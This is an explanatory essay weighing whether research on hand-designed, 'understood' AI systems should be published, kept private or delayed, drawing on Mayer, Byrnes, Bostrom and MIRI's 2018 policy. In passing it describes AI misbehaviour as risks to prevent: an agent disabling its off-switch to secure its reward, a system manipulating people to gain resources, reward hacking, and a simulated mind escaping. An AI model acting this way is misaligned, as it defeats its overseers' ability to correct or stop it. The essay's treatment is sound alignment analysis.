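# Publishing research on AI systems designed to be understood: the case for and against, and where to draw the line

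## What an understood design is, and why publishing it is disputed

An understood design is an AI system whose makers wrote its algorithms for learning, modelling the world and planning, and know why those algorithms work. Engineers build almost all of today's advanced AI systems by choosing a network and a training procedure, and training produces the rest. A few researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend) would prefer to write these algorithms by hand, so that people can reason about the finished system instead of having to examine its internals afterwards. Nobody has yet built an understood design nearly as capable as trained systems. The question of what to publish still arises, because real progress would produce results that could help anyone, careful or not, build a powerful AI.

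### Growing a system and designing one

A large language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, its weights, with random values. The network predicts a piece of text, a formula measures the error, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, $L$ is the error, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. People write this part. After very many repetitions the network can do useful things, but no one can tell from the formula how it does them. Interpretability is the research that tries to find out.

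Johannes C. Mayer's post *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, which sets out a programme for building an understood design, illustrates the difference with arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A programmer writes this in one line that adds the numbers, divides by twelve and keeps the remainder. Training can lead a network to do the same kind of sum with Fourier transforms, which roughly means turning the numbers into waves and combining the waves. Both methods give the right answer, but even if someone translates the network's method into ordinary code, it is harder to follow than the programmer's one line.

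With larger networks, it can be hard to tell even whether the network uses a given kind of method. One team at AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which participants join research projects, investigated whether a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, plans its output ahead or improvises it piece by piece. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) reports that the model often improvised on coding problems, even where earlier work had found planning in other models. In an understood design, nobody would need that experiment, because any planner would be a named piece of code.

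Mayer wants to reach an understood design through world models, which are internal descriptions of the surroundings good enough to predict what happens next and to plan with. People would write the algorithm that infers the model and the algorithms that use it, and the system would fill in the model from experience. Because only the model changes, an argument about the algorithms today still holds after the system has learned a great deal. In a network that keeps training, an update that adds a fact can also change how the network reasons, so an earlier argument about its reasoning may no longer hold.

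He would use the finished system for one narrow task. His example is uploading a human, which means making a running copy of a person's mind on a computer. The task must also be "pivotal", a word alignment researchers use for an achievement that would by itself change humanity's prospects.

The present work is at a much earlier stage than that. A world can be described as a series of states with transitions between them, and Mayer wants an algorithm that finds useful structure in both. It would find concepts such as "tree" in the states, and high-level actions such as "grab object", which combine many small movements, in the transitions. *AI Safety Camp 10* (2024) lists this as a project he would lead from January to April 2025. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* later gave what appears to be his team of three a single sentence, which reports conceptual and theoretical progress on learning patterns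 in simple but open-ended computable environments and doesn't mention a working system. Mayer calls the full problem very hard. He is also "pretty sure" that it has a solution and that the solution would probably save the world, but he doesn't argue for either estimate in his post.

### What people would understand, and what they would not

How much would the makers of such a system really understand? A toy version helps. Suppose a program receives pictures from a street camera. It groups pixels into recurring patterns and gives each new pattern the next free serial number. For every pattern $a$ it counts how often $a$ has appeared, $n(a)$, and how often pattern $b$ came next, $n(a,b)$. Then it stores the ratio:

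$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{n(a,b)}{n(a)}$$

Say pattern 92852384 has appeared 100 times and pattern 8593483 came next on 36 of those occasions. The program stores 0.36.

People can know a good deal about this program without running it. Every stored ratio lies between 0 and 1, and settles towards the true frequency as observations accumulate, provided behaviour on the street doesn't change. The program contains no code that rewrites it. If someone adds a hand-written planner that tries out sequences of actions, with ten possible actions and a maximum depth of five, the planner will examine at most $10^5$, or 100,000, full sequences and none longer than five steps.

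Nobody knows what pattern 92852384 represents. It could be a wheel, or the shadow under a parked van. A serial number that high means the program has already stored more than 92 million patterns, which can pair up in about $8.6 \times 10^{15}$ ways, and no one is going to label them by hand. This matters for alignment because a goal such as keeping away from pedestrians has to refer to some of those patterns. The makers can't be sure which ones, or how they will behave on a street the camera has never seen.

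The two serial numbers and the 0.36 come from a commenter under Mayer's post. The commenter argued that the project is hopelessly impractical if programmers have to write facts such as "tires are black" into the source code, and that if they don't, a learning algorithm will find those facts by itself and store them in a giant structure without labels. Mayer accepts the second outcome. He replied that, ideally, the part that builds the world model has no unlabelled parameters, while the world model it builds has many. He would count even a table of numbered entities as a lot of progress, because researchers don't currently understand the internal structures of neural networks.

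As another reply in the discussion pointed out, ordinary machine learning already has this shape, which is awkward for the definition. People write the algorithm that learns and the algorithm that consults what the system has learned, and they define every form the stored knowledge could take. Only the content that accumulates during learning is opaque. In a language model, backpropagation (the procedure that computes the gradient in the formula above) does the learning, a forward pass through the network does the consulting, and the weights are the store. So the difference between an understood design and ordinary machine learning has to lie in how much of the thinking happens inside the opaque store, not in whether the learning code is legible.

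| Part of the system | Large language model | Understood design |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Legible: gradient descent | Legible: hand-written inference of a world model |
| Planning | Somewhere in the weights, if it occurs | Legible: hand-written search |
| Knowledge of the world | In the weights, without labels | In a separate model, mostly without labels |

The bottom row is the weakest. The commenter estimates that a fair comparison for image recognition would be between a network of 100 million weights and five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. The Python is only slightly easier to read.

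Mayer answers that whoever controls the learner can control the structure of what it learns. He compares this with the advice to avoid "goto", a command in the programming language C that lets a program jump to another line. The rule makes programs easier for people to read, though it contains nothing about how people read. A similar general rule might force a learner to build tidier world models. He also imagines an algorithm that finds the minimum set of concepts a task requires, so that a system could solve the task without being able to think about, say, manipulating humans. He would also like to guarantee that no world model contains a simulation of a dangerous mind detailed enough to act on its own, but he says he doesn't know which property would rule that out. These ideas are sketches, and his critics doubt that they address the hard part of alignment.

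Conjecture, an AI safety company, has pursued a related aim by a different route. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) announced a plan to build "predictably boundable systems", which the company considered a far simpler step than a directly aligned general AI. The plan's current status is unclear. On an undated product page, *Tactics*, Conjecture seeks partners for a programming tool that it calls the foundation of cognitive emulation.

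Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Its original plan, under David "davidad" Dalrymple, included building specialised AI systems to produce mathematical safety guarantees. The programme dropped those systems in November 2025 because Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Since May 2026, its thesis has centred on a toolkit with which AI agents produce formally verified software and models, mainly for cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme now aims to check what trained systems make instead of replacing those systems.

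*Research Agenda*, a proposal for standalone world models, is closer in spirit to Mayer. It aims for a well-organised description of the world that people can navigate, without adding an agent or goals.

### Why publication is in dispute

A capability-relevant result is a finding that could help someone build a more powerful AI system, whatever its intended purpose. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, produces such results fairly often, sometimes on purpose. Dalrymple said in the 2025 interview that ARIA would open-source its verification toolkit so that leading AI companies could use it to improve their models' formal reasoning. He called this a win for both sides because models that reason better would make the toolkit more valuable.

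The overlap is tighter for an understood design, because knowing how to build a mind that people can steer may also mean knowing how to build a mind. This overlap is the source of the whole dispute. One commenter under Mayer's post argued that to show an agent will stay on target as it learns and changes, a researcher has to know how it can change. But a constraint on how generally intelligent systems change is a fact about how they work, so it is part of the instructions for making one. The commenter concluded that a robust alignment scheme would probably be trivial to turn into a recipe for general AI.

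Mayer conceded that this might be true of a complete solution but denied that it was true of partial ones. He argued that a theoretical answer to the stop-button problem, which asks how to build an agent that doesn't interfere when people want to switch it off, would reveal little about how to build a powerful AI, while an algorithm that properly learns a world model of the video game Minecraft would reveal far more. The commenter agreed that partial results can differ in this way. This matters to anyone who hopes to sort results into safe and unsafe ones, but it doesn't help Mayer much with his own work, because he is trying to infer world models.

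Alignment researchers want the planner's structure not to depend on any particular goal, so that its makers can give it the goal they choose. Another commenter under Mayer's post regarded this as a solution to a central part of the alignment problem, but noted that such an understanding would also count as knowing how to code a capable AI. (Someone else objected that the system might still generalise in unpredictable ways.) This creates a further difficulty, because a stranger who obtained the planner could also give it any goal. Mayer doesn't dispute the danger. He writes that anyone who finds the algorithm of intelligence before knowing how to steer it should keep it off GitHub, the public code-sharing site, and ideally shouldn't even run it.

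Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called risks of this kind information hazards, meaning risks that arise when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Some AI researchers say "exfohazard" when the harm falls on the world rather than on the person who learns the information. Bostrom classified these hazards partly by what spreads, and three of his types are relevant to understood designs.

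A data hazard is a risk posed by specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The source code of a working world-model learner would also be this kind of information.

An idea hazard is an idea that can be dangerous even without details. The thought that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be enough guidance for a suitably prepared developer, and Bostrom added that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* raised the same worry about cognitive emulation, warning that even if nothing leaks, the existence of a model with a new architecture would probably lead many others to replicate it, without necessarily keeping its safety properties.

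An attention hazard can arise from material that is already public. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, they may tell an adversary that viruses are a promising weapon and save them from searching through many other options. With an understood design, a respected group might do the same by showing enthusiasm for one old technique among hundreds.

Attention hazards make secrecy harder because, as Bostrom observed, an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Conjecture's announcement, *Cognitive Emulation*, ran into this problem. It said that the company had a new main research direction but would share little technical detail for now, because most other actors were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. The announcement withheld the data and much of the idea but still told competitors where to look. A typology cannot settle whether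 such an arrangement does more good than harm, and Bostrom expressly declined to weigh the harms of information against its benefits.

Researchers who take the problem seriously hold four different views. Some think work on understood designs should wait until alignment is solved, so that there is nothing dangerous to publish in the meantime. Others would do the work now but keep each result private unless someone makes a case for releasing it. A third group would publish by default and keep a result secret only when there is a reason to, because they expect open results to help alignment more than they help capability builders. A fourth group would judge each result separately and withhold it from a given audience once it becomes too useful to capability builders, though Mayer, for one, is unsure where that cutoff lies.

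## The view that the research should wait until alignment is solved

Some critics argue that if searching for the algorithms of intelligence is itself capability research, the search should wait until someone knows how to align the result, and that deciding only what to publish comes too late. The fullest statement of this view is a series of comments from November 2024 on Mayer's *Goal: Understand Intelligence*. The commenter cites *“Endgame safety” for AGI* as his own post, which identifies him as Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera who works on AI alignment, focusing on the algorithms of the brain.

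Byrnes states his rule in reply to Mayer, who had pointed out that opaque contents are a problem for every way of building an AI, and so can't count against Mayer's in particular. Byrnes replied that a problem with every approach to general AI is a reason to pursue none of them yet. He thinks researchers should solve it first, and do capability research when and if they succeed.

### A legible learner with unreadable contents

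Both men accept that the learned world model would be mostly unlabelled. They disagree about how much it helps that people can read the program that learns it. Byrnes draws here on Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, whose main example is a small Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what. In this one, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of those can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The probability of any combination is a product with one factor per variable:

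$$P(s,k,r,w,l) = P(s)\,P(k\mid s)\,P(r\mid s)\,P(w\mid k,r)\,P(l\mid w)$$

The letters stand for season, sprinkler, rain, wetness and slipperiness. If season has four values and every other variable is yes or no, 17 numbers specify the whole model.

The program's diagram looks transparent because its nodes have English labels, but the mathematics never uses them. When Wentworth replaces the labels with random strings, the program's calculations stay the same. The same diagram could also describe how room temperature and exercise, which both vary with the season, affect someone's sleep and, through it, the next day's work. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a system's internal symbols to things in the world, and checking that a node called "tree" tracks trees is the same job as checking a neuron. He suggests that the success of neural networks may even be lucky, because nobody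 looks at unlabelled nodes and assumes they already know what the nodes mean.

A commenter on Byrnes's post, apparently Byrnes himself, called the title too strong. The commenter argued that if one method needs five unlabelled numbers for a task and deep learning needs 5,000, the first is obviously easier to interpret, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either. Mayer objected more sharply, citing the clock-arithmetic example, that Wentworth says only true things but invites a false conclusion from them. Byrnes answered that the programmer's one line has no unlabelled parameters, whereas any system that does a real-world task will have some. He would instead compare a billion unlabelled parameters with a trillion.

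This step of the argument mostly holds, and Mayer concedes the core of it. But Wentworth's test only concerns what symbols mean. Someone who can't say what a node stands for may still know that the planner stops after five steps, and people seldom know that kind of thing about a trained network. Both sides are also guessing how many unlabelled parameters a capable system designed to be understood would need, since nobody has built one.

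*Glass box learners want to be black box* goes after the legibility of the learner itself. Its author thinks people could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but expects the algorithm to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. Part of the support is a theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg. Let $K(p)$ be the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor $p$. If $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then roughly

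$$K(p) \gtrsim n$$

so a predictor that can learn very complex things must itself be complex. The essay also appeals to compression. Fully compressed data looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow more compression, and if understanding is a kind of compression then deep knowledge looks random from outside. Finally there is Blum's speedup theorem, by which some problems have no best algorithm, only an endless series of faster ones.

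The author labels all this "intuitive speculation", which seems fair. Legg's theorem is about predictors that succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity, whereas an AI only has to predict one world. A commenter worked through the proof of Blum's theorem and found that the faster programs get their speed from stored tables of facts that no procedure could have computed, so they seem to have little bearing on programs an engineer might write.

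Mayer's design also rules out the premise, since its algorithms never change and only its world model does. That rule may protect less than it seems to, because a world model good enough to describe a chess program contains something that can plan chess moves, and a hand-written planner could use that ability through the world model. Mayer worries about an extreme version, in which the world model simulates a dangerous mind that escapes. Byrnes thinks this risk is very low and that designers could easily reduce it further. He worries instead about a system that carries out a plan to wipe out humanity even though its planner, value function and other parts all work as designed.

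The glass-box essay reaches a milder conclusion than its title suggests. It concludes that a short algorithm isn't necessarily safe, but that deeper understanding could probably lead to "hopefully much safer" ones, because people could choose more wisely what the system optimises. One reply granted that understanding an AI can prevent particular failures, but added, "Often it just means you know how the AI will kill you."

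### Whether control of the learner is enough

Mayer's main defence is that whoever writes the learner can constrain what it learns. Byrnes doubts that the useful constraints exist at the level of the learner's design. Alignment depends on distinctions such as advising a person versus manipulating them, or finding a brilliant unexpected solution versus reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how the system's success is scored). Knowing that the world model stores its facts as links in a graph does not help a designer with either distinction.

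Mayer disagreed, citing his idea for an algorithm that finds the fewest concepts a task requires, which for very many tasks should leave out human psychology. Byrnes replied that the best way to design a better solar cell, for example, includes running more experiments, which takes resources, and one way to get resources is to manipulate the people who have them. The concept of manipulation is therefore useful for the task, and an algorithm that discards only useless concepts would keep it. He also saw problems with the alternatives. Designers could remove people from the training data, but that causes problems of its own and needs no theory of intelligence anyway. They could search the finished model for its concept of a person, but that brings back the interpretability problem. Or they could put people in a separate hand-made module, but the other modules must still learn from unlabelled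 data, and an algorithm that can learn the concept of a car from street footage will learn the concept of a human too.

This is the best part of Byrnes's case because he describes how the failure would happen, but the argument depends on the task being open-ended. Human psychology is of little use to a system that only calculates the electrical properties of a given crystal. Mayer wants to give his system a narrow task, but his example, uploading a human, would require a great deal of equipment and cooperation.

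Mayer also proposed limiting search. In a planner made of ordinary loops, people can reduce the number of iterations and know what they have reduced, which he thinks gives them much better control than capping a neural network's computing power. Byrnes thinks such limits are nearly useless for safety, because nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans begin or whether they are longer than the intended ones. If the harmful plan takes three steps and the useful one takes six, a limit of five rules out only the useful one.

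Behind these replies is Byrnes's more general belief that broad difficulties stand in the way of any guarantee that an AI won't manipulate people. He calls these difficulties "no-go theorems" (the quotation marks are his), though he gives arguments and no theorem. He compares Mayer to someone who doesn't understand string theory but expects that, if he did, he would see how to build a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can rule out the machine without string theory, using principles they have tested very thoroughly. The analogy shows how confident Byrnes is, but it isn't further evidence for his claim.

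### Working on alignment first

Alignment researchers could keep working in the meantime. Byrnes suggests that they assume the world model is a Bayes net, or has some other known format, and study how that bears on alignment. He guesses that it has "very little" to do with it. If they do find something, they can share it freely, because everyone already knows that Bayes nets exist. He also recommends brain-like AI as a target, since a lot is already known about how the brain works. *Foom & Doom 2* classes such AI as model-based reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns from reward and uses a learned model of its surroundings. For safety purposes, that makes it more like MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, than like a language model.

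Anyone could try the Bayes-net exercise today. A real alignment result would be good evidence for Byrnes's view. If the exercise produced nothing, Byrnes could conclude that the format doesn't matter and Mayer could conclude that a Bayes net is the wrong format, so failure would do little to settle their disagreement.

Mayer thinks this order is backward. He compares it to studying a modern computer's memory chips before learning about logic gates. Someone who doesn't know how a computer works may not even see why storing a bit is important. He reports that work on his project has already made a couple of approaches to alignment seem obvious that wouldn't have seemed so before. He doesn't name them in the thread, so readers can't judge them.

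Another commenter gave a useful reason to doubt that every insight into intelligence helps. Someone might explain how people get a sofa through a doorway by listing mental faculties, such as one that recognises the sofa, one that works out the rotations, and others that plan and carry out the movements. The list doesn't explain how the mind acquired the concept of a sofa, or where the wish not to damage the door comes from. Mayer agreed completely, and said his main problem is how a mind can construct a model of the world. That problem covers the concept of a sofa but not the wish to protect the door, which is closer to what alignment researchers need to control.

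One critic summed up the project as "advance capabilities now, figure out the alignment later." Mayer granted that people could probably work out alignment in advance, and that this might be safer if they could coordinate, but it seems slower to him and he thinks there isn't time. He doesn't estimate how long either route would take. His answer depends on a small group discovering the algorithms of intelligence, and then learning to steer them, before others either solve alignment in the abstract or build something dangerous by training. He calls discovering the algorithms very hard. He expects deep understanding to make alignment much more tractable, especially for a system with a single pivotal task, which would make the steering easier, but nobody has tested this.

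Byrnes's argument also depends on an assumption about time. In his "Endgame safety" post, he expects that getting from current methods to general AI will still take important insights, though he says it is difficult to be very confident. If he is wrong and training alone soon produces general AI, halting work on systems designed to be understood would delay it very little.

### Helping the research and hurting the odds

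Mayer asked how understanding intelligence could fail to be useful for alignment. Byrnes replied that "useful for alignment" can mean helping technical alignment research or raising the odds that the world ends up with aligned AI, and that a release can be very useful in the first sense while lowering those odds. If he posted the source code of a misaligned superintelligence on GitHub tomorrow, alignment researchers could study the real thing and do all sorts of new work, but the post would also doom everyone because other people could run the code.

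This could also happen in a less extreme case. Suppose alignment needs ten units of work, researchers complete one unit a year, and dangerous AI is ten years away. They would finish just in time. If a published result doubles their speed but brings dangerous AI forward to year three, they complete only six units before it arrives. These numbers are invented, but anyone who defends a release because it helps alignment research has to address both how much it speeds up that research and how much sooner it brings dangerous AI.

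Byrnes makes the same point in his earlier post about "endgame safety", his term for work that people can do only once powerful AI is close. He argues that bringing that period forward by some number of years is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for that long and then resume work. He imagines a "Secret Knowledge X" that would let a colleague work out a good alignment idea but is also a key ingredient of general AI. He wouldn't share it, because somebody will probably publish X eventually, the colleague can have the idea then, and there is other work to do in the meantime.

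One commenter objected that almost nobody seriously holds the position Byrnes was attacking, and Byrnes revised the post and regretted its tone. Another agreed with him but said that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, alignment researchers would at some point have run out of things to learn. This commenter thought the field was still very far from that point. A third described how delay could reduce the share of research that goes to alignment. In this scenario, AI systems soon do most research, and one of the three leading companies devotes its systems to safety, so about a third of automated research goes to alignment. Two years later, five more companies that don't care much about safety have caught up, and the share has fallen to an eighth. The commenter listed several doubtful assumptions behind this scenario, including that such systems could do useful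 alignment research.

Taken literally, the source-code example is an argument against publishing. It becomes an argument against doing the research only if Byrnes also assumes that the findings will spread or that the finder will misuse them. He says he would be "super happy" if DeepMind found X and kept it from competitors, because the company could move more slowly and its safety team could use the knowledge. Mayer's rule is not to release, and ideally not to run, an algorithm he can't yet steer. This answers much of the example, though others might still find the algorithm independently.

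Byrnes thinks a leak from Mayer's project would be unusually bad, partly because he expects a successful understood design to need much less computing power than a language model, probably by orders of magnitude. If training a system cost a million dollars instead of a billion, governments would have far more builders to watch. Byrnes thinks general AI could run on a single consumer graphics card. He also expects such a design to learn from less data, which would make a sudden jump in ability more likely and leave less time with clumsy systems of roughly human level. The design might also lack some features that arguably make language models safer, such as their reliance on human concepts and the reasoning they write out in words. He weighs these risks against a modest gain in legibility, which he calls "a very minor reason" to prefer Mayer's approach.

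Mayer fully accepts the point about governance. But the efficiency figures are forecasts about a machine that doesn't exist, and Byrnes's statement about the graphics card is a personal estimate. Byrnes also raised the possibility that language models would plateau, in which case Mayer's project would be capability research with no safety benefit. Language models have kept improving since then, so this concern is weaker for now than it was.

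### Alignment theory as a recipe

The claim that a robust alignment scheme would also be a recipe for general AI came from a different commenter, who was replying to Mayer's concession that people could work out alignment in advance and doubted it. The claim is a problem for Byrnes as well as Mayer. Researchers may be able to define alignment only within a theory of intelligence, just as geometers can define a tetrahedron only within some kind of space. If so, they can't finish alignment first and leave capabilities for later, because solving alignment would also give them most of what they need for capabilities, and a researcher who had waited would still end up with something dangerous.

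Mayer answered with partial results. One could prove, for instance, that a self-modifying agent never makes a change it expects to lower its utility, the measure of how well its goals are met. The commenter counted such constraints as part of the recipe. That may be right for a complete set of constraints, but this one specifies only what an agent should do with its expectations, not how to form accurate ones, which is a large part of what makes a system capable.

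A little arithmetic shows why his other example, the stop-button problem, is hard. Say the agent gets value $V$ for finishing its task and nothing if people switch it off first, which they will do with probability $p$. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect $(1-p)V$. If it disables the button, it can expect $V$, so it disables the button. A designer might add a reward for shutdown, but if the reward is larger than $V$, the agent will want to press the button itself. None of this depends on how the agent learned what a button is, which supports Mayer's view that a theoretical solution would reveal little. (An engineer who wanted to install the solution would still have to find the button somewhere in the world model.)

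Byrnes and Mayer both accept that some parts of a solution reveal less than the whole. If so, researchers could safely do some alignment work before the rest, as Byrnes wants. But someone would have to judge which parts are safe, and Mayer expects that a researcher who works only on those parts will think more slowly and develop poorer models of intelligence.

Byrnes still has to make that judgement while he waits. In his "Endgame safety" post, he describes alignment researchers asking him how he thinks future AI will work. He declines to discuss some aspects because his opinions are "either wrong or infohazards". He could tell people in confidence, but he may not know them well, or they may plan to publish, and he suggests that secrets may be "a giant awful mess" that he doesn't want to take on.

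## The view that results should be kept private by default

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, adopted a policy of keeping most results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the reasons in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post he wrote with other staff.

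The policy is the closest precedent for Mayer's situation, because MIRI was trying to do something similar. It wanted a replacement for gradient descent that would be transparent and easy to align from the start, and it hoped to identify parts of cognition that people could recognise as such. Soares didn't expect the new methods to classify pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't tell how much the work had in common with Mayer's.

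Soares measured progress by "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten he was confused about infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought MIRI could similarly clarify ideas such as "optimization" and then pass the clearer concepts on to whoever builds powerful AI. MIRI therefore always meant to release its findings eventually, and the policy concerned when and to whom.

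### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares's central argument compares two pieces of mathematics. A computer normally stores a measurement as a single number, which may be slightly wrong. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound instead, and each operation returns bounds that are sure to contain the right answer. To multiply two intervals, a program can compute all four products of their end points and keep the smallest and the largest:

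$$[a,b]\times[c,d]=[\min(ac,ad,bc,bd),\ \max(ac,ad,bc,bd)]$$

If a room is between 2 and 2.1 metres wide and between 3 and 3.2 metres long, its area is between 6 and 6.72 square metres. Calculating this range, which is called interval arithmetic, takes more work than one multiplication, so discovering the method would not speed up the calculations inside neural networks. People use it only to get a guarantee about the error. Soares wrote that if alignment insights are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that capability researchers adopt them.

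Probability theory is more worrying. It can't recognise a cat by itself, and an engineer can build a network that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. But it was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. When engineers train a network to label pictures, for example, the error they try to reduce is usually

$$L=-\log p(\text{correct label}\mid\text{picture})$$

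which treats the network's outputs as probabilities. The mathematicians who first studied games of chance couldn't have seen this coming.

Soares argued that alignment researchers are in the same position. They can't tell in advance which kind of insight they have, because they can't predict what other ideas it will lead to. Since publication can't be undone, he concluded that MIRI should delay releases, perhaps for a very long time, while it finds out what follows from each insight. He also expected MIRI's future staff to make better decisions about which findings to develop and which groups should see them. He acknowledged that delay gives other people less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that someone else will waste effort finding it independently.

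The comparison gives researchers a good reason to be unsure, but being unsure doesn't automatically favour secrecy. Let $p$ be the chance that an insight resembles probability theory, $H$ the harm of publishing it if it does, and $B$ the benefit of publishing it if it resembles interval arithmetic. Publishing everything is better than publishing nothing when

$$(1-p)\,B > p\,H$$

If $p$ is one in ten, secrecy is better only when the harm is more than nine times the benefit. Soares doesn't estimate any of these quantities, and he says he is only trying to convey how he thinks about the decision. $H$ is only the danger that one publication adds, which could be small even if the total danger is enormous. Someone who expects powerful AI to kill everyone could easily overestimate it.

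$p$ is probably higher for an understood design than for most alignment research, because a world-model learner is meant to be a working part of a capable system. Mayer's stop-button example looks more like interval arithmetic.

Soares conceded that the argument weakens if powerful AI is near. If deep learning is already close to producing general AI, new foundations for optimization will have little time to influence capability research, and most of MIRI's effect will come from work that applies directly to deep learning. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how near powerful AI was, and Soares wouldn't commit to a policy that was safe only if it was near.

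This concession has since become more important. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median estimate was that general AI would arrive in nine years (the mean was 14.6, and one researcher said 52). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also made some staff think it more plausible that people could build dangerous AI with few or no further algorithmic advances. If so, keeping an algorithm secret matters less, because others don't need it to build dangerous AI.

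### Thinking in a closed room

MIRI's second argument for privacy would apply even if none of its insights turned out to be dangerous. Its researchers knew that their work might help people build more capable AI. Checking whether a particular idea would do so takes a lot of mental effort, and they usually hadn't done it when the idea began to form, so they shied away from the idea. Soares thought this kept them out of a wide area that might contain most of the deep ideas they were looking for. Researchers who intend to publish are in effect limiting themselves to ideas that are certainly safe, which rules out most of the promising ones because those are only probably safe.

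The policy lets researchers share an idea with colleagues immediately and consider its dangers only if someone wants to release it. Before the policy, MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to publish logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI published it, and Soares himself says that machine learning researchers don't use it.

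He cites his own experience and reports from colleagues as evidence. MIRI had set up closed retreats and research rooms, where everyone knew that nobody would share the ideas outside, except perhaps after a long and irritating process. Researchers said they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went further.

These reports are some evidence, since people who flinch are well placed to notice it. But the reports come from people who had already chosen the policy, and Soares doesn't say how many ideas or results came from open and closed sessions. A retreat also changes several things at once. For example, Soares mentions that people in a closed room stop worrying about how their work will look to others.

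MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) gives another reason for caution. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in quiet rural places, and they reported surprisingly large benefits, including faster coordination and shorter feedback cycles. Staff had also noticed over the years that small retreats seem to produce unusually many good conversations. They attributed much of this to the novelty and limited length of a retreat and suspected other causes, but didn't mention secrecy. Perhaps a few days in the country with colleagues would have made the earlier brainstorming sessions freer even if everyone had planned to publish.

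Some of Soares's reasons for keeping results private are really reasons not to spend time writing papers. He compares MIRI's early work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood much about electromagnetism but could only record it in hundreds of pages of notes. Other scientists could reasonably wait until James Clerk Maxwell reduced it to a few equations. Soares thought that few people would benefit from MIRI's half-confused thoughts and that explaining them would slow the research.

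That may well be true, but a group can publish its work without explaining it. One reader suggested that MIRI post its rough notes online once it was confident they were safe, because dedicated people would read even fragments. Faraday's notes were useful to Maxwell, after all.

### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares listed five costs of the policy:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
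- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without its insights.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to offset the damage to hiring, and he wasn't very worried about slowing others down, because few people seemed to be using its insights anyway. He thought MIRI would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full, but he still expected the policy to speed up its research significantly overall.

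Readers of the 2018 post pointed to people whom secrecy would harm without their having any say in it. A student who planned a dissertation on AI systems with limited agency worried about spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader was concerned about bright newcomers who might join MIRI in five years and would want to start thinking along the right lines now. In a further comment, a reader observed that one team may overlook a fatal flaw that several teams would be unlikely to miss. Secrecy makes it harder for other teams to find such a flaw, which is a serious loss for an understood design because the whole reason for writing its algorithms by hand is that people can check them.

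MIRI was also able to adopt a policy that others can't. Soares explained that it hadn't done so years earlier because funding and outreach were more pressing then. By 2020 MIRI was spending more than $7 million a year, and that year it received $4.38 million from a single funder, Open Philanthropy. A researcher in Mayer's position, who recruits a small team through a public programme, has to show strangers some of the research before they will join.

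### Extending the rule to other researchers

Soares applied a weaker version of this thinking to interpretability in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He still supported the research but didn't think all of it should stay open indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would hinder the growth it needed. But if the field ever learned enough to make a real difference to humanity's chances, he expected it to stumble on serious capability improvements first, and its researchers would need to start keeping results private before then. Interpretability studies trained networks, so these lessons apply only partly to systems designed to be understood.

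He wanted researchers from different organisations to form a trusted circle, share freely within it and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He also said that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with research aimed directly at capabilities, long before worrying about interpretability. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) refers to a growing number of other researchers who argued that the field isn't entirely harmless.

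The main reply was that Soares had treated interpretability as a search for insights, when much of it is building tools. Tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small things, as happened with the software libraries that engineers use to build neural networks. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead after five years if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models. This is a good objection for software that many people need, but a weaker one for a single insight that a small group can work out on a blackboard. An understood design would involve both. Mayer's search for useful structure in a world is mostly theory so far, but a working world-model learner would be a large program with many bugs.

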